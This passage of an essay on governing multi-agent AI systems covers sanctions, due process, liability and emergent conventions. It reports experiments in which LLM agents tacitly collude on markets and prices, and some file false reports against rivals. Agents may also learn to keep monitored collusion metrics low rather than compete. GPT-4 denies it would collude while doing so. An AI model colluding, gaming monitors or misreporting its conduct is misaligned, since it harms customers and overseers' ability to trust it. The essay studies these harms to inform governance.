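The formula has a drawback that would be hard to see in runs of fifteen rounds. The penalty for false reports grows much faster than the credit for true ones, so any agent that is sometimes wrong eventually loses its influence. An honest agent that is right nine times in ten would fall to 0.36 after a hundred reports and 0.22 after two hundred. To avoid this, a long-running group would have to stop counting old mistakes.

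### A ban with and without penalties

In an experiment on collusion, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether agents need penalties or whether a clear written rule is enough. Two agents each ran a firm and decided each round how much of two products to make. They could not talk to each other, but such agents often divide the market anyway, with each firm taking one product. The researchers paired three small models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with copies of themselves and with one another.

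The firms divided the market severely in 50% of the 90 runs without any rule, and in 44.4% of runs where the prompt contained a written ban on collusion. Agents running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it.

In another 90 runs, the researchers published a "governance graph", a map of every standing a firm could have and what would move it from one to another. A program monitored the market for signs of division. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profits, and as a last resort suspended it. Every round, both agents read a notice of what the program was monitoring, their current standing and how to recover. A firm could return to good standing by competing again. Severe market division fell to 5.6% of runs.

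Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that sanctions can change what agents do. It probably overstates the effect of the penalties, because the agents also received regular feedback, which the written ban did not provide. The program also tracked much the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the researchers later used to grade collusion. The agents may have learned to keep those figures down, which is slightly different from learning to compete.

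Other arrangements may work better than penalties. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) adapted both costly punishment and the governance graph for a market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3, and gradually added agents that cheated. The best of the eight conditions was mediation, in which two traders could hand their deal to a neutral program that either delivered both sides' goods or cancelled the trade. Fewer trades then depend on a partner's honesty, which leaves less cheating to punish.

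### Who may punish?

In these experiments, the researchers decided who could penalise whom, but on the cluster, the four laboratories would have to show that they have the right to take machine hours from the fifth.

In the *Second Treatise*, Locke argued that everyone in the state of nature has a right to enforce its moral law. He reasoned that the law would be useless if nobody could enforce it, and that since people there are equals, if one person has the right to enforce it, everyone must. Locke admitted that this would seem a strange doctrine, but pointed out that states punish foreigners who never consented to their laws, which he thought they could justify only by a right that everyone has by nature. He added that anyone may punish an offender to prevent further offences, but only the victim may claim compensation.

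This right would let the four laboratories punish only wrongs that exist before anyone votes, such as taking far more of a shared machine than is fair. If any share up to twelve hours would be fair, the fifth laboratory does wrong by using eleven only if the ten-hour cap binds it. The four cannot make the cap binding by punishing those who ignore it.

Locke also saw the main danger in his own doctrine, which is that people who judge their own cases favour themselves and their friends, and punish others too harshly out of anger. He thought government was the proper remedy, though not absolute monarchy, because an absolute monarch also judges his own case. An AI agent may feel no anger, but its instructions can make it just as partial. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiment, the false reports came from agents that gained when a competitor disappeared.

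This is a good reason to let anyone report a breach but leave the verdict to someone with nothing to gain from it. The fifth laboratory might object that one of its accusers breaks the cap too. In "Casting the First Stone" (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people who have done the same wrong can lose the standing to condemn it, even if what they say is true. A hypocritical laboratory should therefore not act as judge, but its report may still be accurate, so the judge should look at the evidence.

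Locke wanted punishments to be proportionate to the offence and severe enough to make it a bad bargain. These aims conflict when most breaches go unnoticed. If other agents notice only one breach in ten, deterring a breach worth three hours takes a 30-hour penalty, which seems far too harsh. Better monitoring would be fairer, since a penalty of 3 hours and 20 minutes would be enough if they noticed nine in ten.

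### When most of the accused are innocent

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 agents and 5% of them break a rule. A checker catches 90% of the offenders but also flags 10% of the agents that kept the rule.

| | Broke the rule | Kept the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged agents, about 32%, are guilty. The checker is right about 90% of all agents, but so many agents are innocent that those it wrongly flags outnumber the offenders. If the cluster suspended every flagged agent for a day, 95 of the 140 days of suspension would be undeserved.

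The share of flagged agents who are guilty depends heavily on how common offences are. If half the agents broke the rule, 90% of those flagged would be guilty. Ye and Steinhardt's groups contained that many bad actors, so a checker that looked reliable there could flag mostly innocent agents in a group where nearly everyone complies. The more compliant group would have fewer agents with a motive to file false reports, though.

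Repeated checks make wrongful expulsion more likely. Suppose the checker makes a fresh decision each day and an agent is expelled after three recorded offences. If offences stay on the record and the checker's mistakes are independent, an agent that never broke a rule would have a 59% chance of expulsion within 30 days. If the mistakes have a lasting cause, they would fall on the same agent repeatedly. For example, the fifth laboratory's unusually long jobs might look suspicious every day, and it could be expelled on the third day.

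A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If a second checker with the same error rates examined the 140 flagged agents, it would confirm about 40 of the guilty and 10 of the innocent, so about 81% of those who failed both checks would be guilty. A copy of the first checker would probably repeat its mistakes.

A single flag is therefore a good reason to ask questions, and perhaps to pause a job briefly, but a poor reason to expel anyone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built some of this caution into their ladder of sanctions. The program suspended firms 12 times and refused 244 other requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. It used milder sanctions more often, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

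### Notice, a hearing and an appeal

Courts give accused people protections partly because any system of accusation makes mistakes. The accused must be able to learn the rule beforehand, answer the charge, and ask someone else to review the verdict.

It is easy to warn a software agent, but the warning has no effect if the laboratory later starts a new instance without that message in its context. The laboratory's staff need the warning too, because they may have given the agent the instruction that caused the breach. The notices in the collusion experiment are a good model because they covered both what each firm had done and how it could recover.

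A hearing gives the agent a chance to supply facts that the checker missed. For example, the agent may have exceeded the cap to save data from a failing disk. Its account would be weak evidence, since language models sometimes invent explanations, so the judge should compare it with logs that neither side could edit. The fifth laboratory also needs to see the evidence against it. If a job is damaging the machine, the operator can pause it immediately and hear the agent's explanation an hour later, as long as the operator can restart the job.

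Someone also has to decide whose account is true. *CoopEval* (2026) notes that when a group relies on reputation, every other player has to judge a dispute between two players correctly. Most of the others will know little about the dispute, which is another reason to have a single public verdict.

The laboratory should be able to appeal to a judge that is likely to make different mistakes from the first, such as a person or a system with new evidence. A successful appeal should restore the lost hours and clear the laboratory's record, so that the overturned verdict doesn't count toward a later expulsion. People cannot review 140 cases every day, so the cluster could let software handle warnings and keep human judges for suspensions and expulsions.

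### What does a penalty do to software?

A fine may not affect an AI agent the way it affects a person, who remembers it and has less money afterward. The agent may have no money of its own, and the instance that broke the rule may stop running before anyone reaches a verdict.

Penalties can still deter agents if they affect something the agents were instructed to pursue. The fines in the collusion experiment probably worked because the firms' task was to make profits and they learned from the notices what collusion would cost. An agent told to finish an analysis by Friday regardless of expense might ignore the same fine. Deterrence therefore depends on the goal the laboratory gave the agent and on whether each new instance learns about the penalty.

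The other laboratories could instead revoke the agent's access. This prevents further harm even if the agent cares about nothing, but it fails if the laboratory can restart the agent under a new name. Under the escalating reputation vote with *k* at 3, one false report cuts a new agent's reputation from 2/3 to 1/3, and a restart would bring it back to 2/3. "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) showed that when people can change names freely, a group has to treat newcomers with some distrust, which is unfair to the honest ones. Banning the laboratory would avoid this, but it would also exclude the laboratory's well-behaved agents.

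Retraining may remove the cause of the offence, but it resembles repair more than punishment, and usually only the model's developer can do it. It would also affect customers who had nothing to do with the cluster. For many breaches, the laboratory could rewrite the agent's instructions instead, and the other four could make that a condition of letting it back in.

The view that punishment should make wrongdoers suffer what they deserve makes no sense for a system that cannot suffer. If a future system could suffer, those who punished it would have to show that it was responsible for what it did. The philosopher John Danaher warned in a 2016 article of a "retribution gap", in which people harmed by a robot want somebody to blame but nobody deserves the blame. They might then blame someone who was merely nearby, such as the researcher who happened to be on duty.

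### Should the laboratory pay?

Taking machine hours from an agent as a sanction harms the people who needed those hours. Ruan and Zhang make this explicit by designing every sanction to pass through a chain of ownership to a responsible person. They argue that if owners answer for their agents, and most owners are reasonable, the group as a whole will behave well.

The case for making principals pay is strong. They chose the agent, wrote its instructions and gain from its work, and they have money to compensate victims. If they did not have to pay, they could keep the profits of a reckless agent and leave the losses to others. Common-law countries already treat employers in roughly this way. A company must usually pay for harm its employees do in the course of their work, even if the company itself was careful.

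However, a laboratory may have to pay for a breach even though it did everything right. The model may have a hidden fault that only its developer could have found, or another laboratory's agent may have deceived the laboratory's own agent. A small laboratory may be unable to afford the risk, and a dishonest firm could avoid paying by putting its agents in a subsidiary with no assets. Laboratories that must pay for every breach also have a reason to hide breaches, though the cluster could reduce this problem by charging less to a laboratory that reports its own agent.

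Ruan and Zhang's argument also relies too much on the owners. In the collusion experiment, the two firms together made about 19% more profit without any rule than with the governance graph, though fines account for some of the difference. An owner who looked only at profits would have been pleased with the agent. Making agents accountable to their owners does little for outsiders unless the owners are also accountable to those outsiders.

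Locke's distinction between reparation and punishment suggests a fair rule. If the fifth laboratory's agent takes three hours that belonged to another laboratory, the fifth should give back three hours even if it was not at fault. Being innocent does not entitle it to another laboratory's time, and it can seek compensation from the developer if the model was defective. A further penalty needs more justification, such as proof that the laboratory ignored a warning or ordered the breach. The same rule should protect the fifth laboratory when the accusation is false. Those who ran the check should return the hours it lost, and a laboratory that knowingly made a false report should also face a penalty.

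### Harm that no single laboratory caused

Sometimes the victim cannot say who should pay. Suppose one agent lists old files on a cluster, a second marks a hospital's folder as unused because nobody has opened it for a year, and a third deletes it. Each agent has acted reasonably, and no laboratory has been careless.

In the interview by Franklin and Rachman, Christian List calls such cases "responsibility gaps" and asks whether we should treat the harm like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame. The law can instead hold a company liable even if none of its employees, managers or directors is, and some countries have extended this from civil to criminal liability. List thinks companies offer a template for AI systems, though he does not claim that all of it carries over. A court can take a company's assets, and he asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

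The laboratories could each pay a deposit into a common fund before their agents work together. The fund would compensate the hospital without anyone having to decide which of the three agents was most to blame. Because the laboratories would have to refill it, they would also have a reason to fix how their agents divide such work. This would make sense even if the agents did not meet List's conditions for being a group agent, because the fund could pay compensation whether or not the group has a mind.

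A fund could also let the laboratories avoid paying in full. If the hospital's losses are ten times what the fund holds, the laboratories might argue that their liability ends there, as shareholders in a limited company can, even though the hospital never agreed to that limit. The laboratories should therefore have to insure against the largest loss their agents could plausibly cause, and the cover should last for some years after the group breaks up. Otherwise they could close the group right after an accident and start another with the same agents, the same faulty procedure and an empty fund.

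## Who answers for rules that emerge without a decision?

The agents on the shared cluster swap time slots every day. Suppose that after a few months none of them answers an offer to swap a slot shorter than two hours. No agent proposed this rule, and the laboratories never voted on it. Each agent found that short offers usually got no reply, so it stopped making and answering them. The fifth laboratory runs many short jobs and can no longer get the swaps it needs. Nobody has broken an agreement or exceeded their instructions, so it is unclear whom the laboratory should complain to.

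Baronchelli raises the same problem for whole markets. When thousands of agents deal with one another, they settle on going prices, standard terms and a shared sense of which offers are serious. A principal who tells an agent to bargain has authorised its bargains, but not the terms that come to prevail across the market. Nobody has authorised those, so they have no author in Hobbes's sense, even though every later bargain has to fit them.

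### How agents settle on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment in which groups of 24 agents played a naming game. Software repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see what had happened in its last five meetings, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. The four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, are now old.

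With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about round 15, but Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed.

In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4% of the time if it matched its first partner and switched 97.3% of the time if it didn't. Once one letter became slightly more common, agents using it matched more often and kept it, while the others failed more often and switched to it.

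Groups also favoured particular letters. In 10,000 trials, an agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Choices were still even at the second meeting, but agents chose M about 56% of the time at the third. Much of the difference came from agents that had failed twice. They switched to M 85% of the time when their latest partner had chosen M, but switched to Q only 45% of the time when their latest partner had chosen Q. This small advantage grew as the game went on, and groups tended to settle on M.

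Baronchelli concludes that someone could inspect every agent and miss the preference that ends up governing the group. That is true if the inspector only asks each agent for its first choice. But the figures for the third meeting come from testing single agents with short histories, so an inspector who ran the same tests could have found the preference. With five remembered meetings, there are 1,024 possible histories to test if agents choose between two letters, and ten billion if they choose among ten. Real negotiations are far more varied, so in practice testing the whole group may be the only way to find such a preference.

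A few agents that never change their answer can overturn a settled name. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter and measured how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Someone may therefore have deliberately caused a convention that looks unplanned. If one laboratory had told its agent never to answer short offers, the fifth laboratory would know whom to blame for the two-hour rule.

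### Prices that rise without an agreement

Which letter a group uses matters little, but a similar process can cost people money. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied firms that set prices by Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each price will earn in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. The programs consistently learned to charge more than they would under competition, without communicating. They also learned to punish a price cut with low prices for a limited time and then gradually return to high ones. This happened even when the firms had different costs, when the number of firms changed, and when demand was uncertain.

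Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents in much the same market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The market's formula for demand gives these results for each period:

| Situation | Price | Profit per firm | Total units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm charges its best price, given the other's | 1.47 | 22.3 | 94 |
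| One owner sets both prices | 1.92 | 33.7 | 73 |
| One firm undercuts the other | 1.66 and 1.92 | 41.2 and 20.1 | 84 |

If both firms charge 1.92, either can gain 7.5 in a single period by undercutting the other. But if the other firm responds and both prices fall to 1.47, each firm earns 11.4 less per period than before. One period of lower prices more than cancels the gain, so a firm that expects retaliation has good reason to leave its price alone.

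Fish and colleagues ran the agents in the main experiment on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and told them to maximise long-run profit. Each agent could see both firms' prices for the last 100 periods and its own notes, but the agents could not communicate. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, for 300 periods per run. In both prompts, they told the agents to explore different pricing strategies. In the first, they also told them to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they suggested risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a firm usually sells more by charging less than its competitor.

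With the second prompt, the average price near the end was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price and the single owner's price. With the first prompt, it was clearly higher, sometimes above the single owner's price, and the firms' combined profit came close to the maximum. When asked, agents given the first prompt said that lower prices sell more. They already knew this, so the second prompt did not lower prices by telling them something new.

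Some of the difference came from caution about price wars, which agents with the first prompt mentioned more often in their notes. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the runs to early periods and replaced an agent's plans with a warning against price wars. Over 3,024 trials, the warning raised prices by an average of 0.039. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount.

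This is good evidence that the agents acted on their notes, but the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive price and the single owner's price. Actual retaliation was also weak. When a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, agents with the first prompt charged only about one cent less in the next period. A firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would still have gained against this response, although a cut that large might have provoked a stronger one. The high prices may therefore result more from agents rarely testing whether undercutting was profitable than from a real threat of punishment.

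The problem seems to persist in newer models. Fish and colleagues report that their results held when they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. A careful merchant might not learn of the risk by asking the model. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. Two honest merchants could each get that answer and still overcharge their customers. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

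### Is following a convention a way of consenting?

Following a convention in the naming game would not meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, because nobody put a question to the agents or gave them time to object.

The agents also had no realistic alternative. Suppose an agent's principal much prefers Q, but the other 23 agents all use M. The agent gains 100 points at each meeting by using M and loses 50 by using Q. Choosing Q would be foolish, so the agent's use of M doesn't show that its principal accepts M, just as staying on the ship doesn't show that Hume's passenger consents to the captain's authority. All 24 principals could prefer Q while each agent kept using M because the others did.

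Conventions can still create duties without consent. Hume described two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. If one suddenly stops, he may wrong the other, who was relying on him. Likewise, a driver must keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses, because using the other would be dangerous. These duties depend on what others rely on. Nobody on the cluster relies on short offers going unanswered, so the fifth laboratory does nothing wrong by making them, and it can fairly ask the others to reply.

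Unlike the agents in the naming game, either merchant in the pricing experiment could lower its price tomorrow. A merchant who learns that its agent is keeping prices high and leaves it running has accepted the arrangement in a fairly ordinary sense, but that acceptance cannot bind the customers. A customer can buy an item at 1.69 without agreeing that this should be the going price, and may find the same price everywhere else.

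### People with no agent in the dealings

Customers who buy at 1.69 pay about 15% more than they would at the competitive price, and others stop buying. If prices rose to 1.92, sales would fall from 94 units to 73. The people who went without would not appear in any record of the bargains, and they could not complain that their agent had made a bad deal, because they had made no deal.

People can also lose out because of how agents judge text. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which assistants based on language models chose between products, and between academic papers, using descriptions written by people or by language models. The assistants favoured the descriptions written by language models, and did so more than human judges did. If agents like these screen job applications, someone who writes her own may do worse, even if she never deals with an agent herself.

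Having a shopping agent may not be enough to protect a customer. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the agents' biases. Customers lost out, even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* that people could be treated more equally if every user's agent got the same budget in a special currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. They take the idea from Ronald Dworkin, who thought a division was fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a more capable agent might bid more skilfully with the same budget. The auction would also leave out people who have no agent or do not want one.

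It would be better to let people get the same terms without an agent than to give everyone a free one, because they would then have to delegate their affairs to software to be treated fairly. A seller could offer its agent-negotiated discounts to anyone who asks, and an employer could check whether its screening agent ranks an application differently after another model has rewritten it in its own style. Outsiders probably don't need a vote on every price or custom, but they should have a say in the limits on agents' customs that affect who gets a job or a home. They can have that say as citizens when a legislature sets the limits.

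### Power without an office

Someone can govern a market without giving orders to anyone in it. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) considers the power of "algorithmic intermediaries", systems that connect people, such as search engines, marketplaces and messaging services. These systems can monitor the dealings that pass through them and change them as they happen. Lazar does not want to abolish this power, and argues that it can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures, and is used by those with the authority to do so.

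The agents in the pricing experiment set high prices while they could see every price their competitor had charged for 100 periods. The operator of a real marketplace could show those prices immediately, a week late or not at all, and that choice might considerably affect the going price even if the operator set no prices itself. Similarly, the cluster's operator could list short offers first and perhaps end the two-hour rule within days.

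Social structures such as laws, roles and shared norms make some outcomes more likely for some people. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) nevertheless prefers to say that only agents exercise power, though structures often determine who has it. On that view, the two-hour rule has no power over the fifth laboratory, but the four laboratories whose agents ignore that laboratory's offers may have some. Lazar allows that even an unorganised set of people, such as everyone who uses Facebook, can have power over others.

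This shows more clearly who has power than who should answer for it. Unorganised merchants have no office that can receive a complaint. The operator has one and can change the conditions under which the merchants' agents deal. It is therefore reasonable to ask the operator to investigate and explain a problem, even if it did not cause the problem and should not have to pay for it.

Even if the operator then changed what the agents could see and prices fell, that would not show that it had the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with other things, such as public acceptance. The public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their misconduct came out. Automation makes such mistakes more likely, because people stop questioning systems they use every day,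 computers seem objective, and companies keep their methods secret.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that accuracy and fairness are also the wrong test of legitimacy, because they concern how well someone uses a power rather than whether that person should have it at all. Their example is COMPAS, software that gives US judges a risk score for people awaiting trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over a decision that had belonged to the state. Making the scores more accurate or less biased would be worthwhile, but it would not justify a private firm having that influence.

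They do not think every automated decision needs a new justification. An employer entitled to choose its staff may use software to help. A new justification is needed when automation adds a decision-maker or changes what an existing one can do. Merchants are entitled to set their own prices, but agents that hold prices up together give them much of the benefit of a price agreement, and that right does not obviously cover this.

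Stone and Mittelstadt also find that the main theories of state legitimacy do not fit automated decisions well. Consent often fails because the systems are opaque and people cannot avoid them. Appealing to reasons that everyone could accept can help but leaves many questions open. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation.

Emergent terms make all three harder to apply. People have no document to accept or reject, and there is no proposer who could give reasons for the terms. A legislature may not hear about a custom until after the custom has changed. But it can authorise somebody to look for harmful customs and correct them, without approving every custom itself. That is a good reason to share Stone and Mittelstadt's optimism.

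### Who should correct them?

The five laboratories could vote on the two-hour rule, and if they kept it, it would become their own decision. Thousands of merchants and millions of customers cannot vote on every price, so somebody has to act for them.

Hobbes would have put a single sovereign in charge. A national legislature could create one for agents within its borders, but covering agents that trade internationally would require a treaty. A single authority could settle disputes between platforms and would at least give people one place to complain. The main gap is accountability for the sovereign's own mistakes. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Daryl Levinson, explains that on the strictest Hobbesian view the sovereign is the only source of law and so cannot be subject to it. On that view, a customer harmed by the sovereign's rules would have nowhere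 to appeal. Some agents might also be beyond the sovereign's reach. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents on blockchain networks that hold their own cryptographic keys and can keep running without any single authority's permission.

Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. A platform can act quickly because it sees every deal and can suspend an agent immediately. Its authority comes from owning the service and from users accepting terms they usually cannot change. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, calls the widespread tolerance of such centralised and barely accountable rule online "implicit feudalism". Gowder (2023), in *The Networked Leviathan*, gives examples of harm platforms have done by failing to govern their users, including Facebook's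 unwitting part in the genocide of the Rohingya in 2017.

A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may profit from high prices and so have little reason to look for their cause. Even a well-run platform could not correct a custom that formed between its agents and another platform's. Outsiders would have no rights under terms they never accepted.

Baronchelli prefers to divide the powers among several institutions, as markets already do. For prices, a platform could keep the records, a competition authority could investigate, and a court could decide what the merchants owed. A legislature would authorise each of them, which would give customers some influence as voters. Baronchelli's test is whether someone harmed by the combined result of many agents' dealings can reach a person or body with the authority to put it right. Such an arrangement would also supply the authority missing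 from the experiment with penalties for collusion, where the researchers gave themselves the power to fine.

In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) also want several centres of authority, but warn against filling them with more software that supervises software. They want people to define and record every agent's objectives, so that others can trace its actions to a person. Such records would help when an agent has followed a bad instruction, but less with emergent prices, because in the pricing experiment they would show only that each firm had asked for long-run profit.

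Dividing the powers leaves harms that nobody notices unaddressed, because an appeal starts with a complaint. Customers, for example, can't see what price they would otherwise have paid. The competition authority would need the power to investigate without a complaint, for instance by running copies of the merchants' agents in a test market, as Fish and colleagues did. The institutions might also pass a difficult case back and forth, unless the law gave one of them the final decision.

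Some harm happens too fast for an appeal to help. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Tomašev and colleagues fear that agents could cause something similar. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade, and ask how far trouble inside it can spread to the ordinary economy. They expect such an economy to emerge by accident, with very little to contain its effects.

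Tomašev and colleagues would prefer people to build agent markets deliberately and limit those effects. The agents might trade in their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. Software would monitor the trading and freeze suspicious transactions, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. They recommend starting with small trials, such as managing a university's energy grid or allocating water in a farming district. Regulators and firms would run these trials together and would need the support of everyone involved. In the farming district, that should include farmers without an agent.

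A boundary of this kind limits damage, but it doesn't make the terms inside fair. The two-hour rule could emerge in a bounded market as easily as in an open one. The boundary is also hard to maintain, because no single participant controls it. If one firm lets its agents resell the university's energy credits elsewhere, problems can spread through that link to everyone. The proposal also does little for markets that are already open, where merchants are starting to use pricing agents.

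Tomašev and colleagues also propose that the law treat a coordinated system of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a company. This would suit agents that share a task and procedures, but it fits two rival merchants poorly because they have no common organisation or funds. It would be simpler to make each merchant give back what it gained. With the second prompt, each firm earned about 6.3 more per period than it would have at the competitive price, and it should not keep that money just because nobody meant to raise prices.
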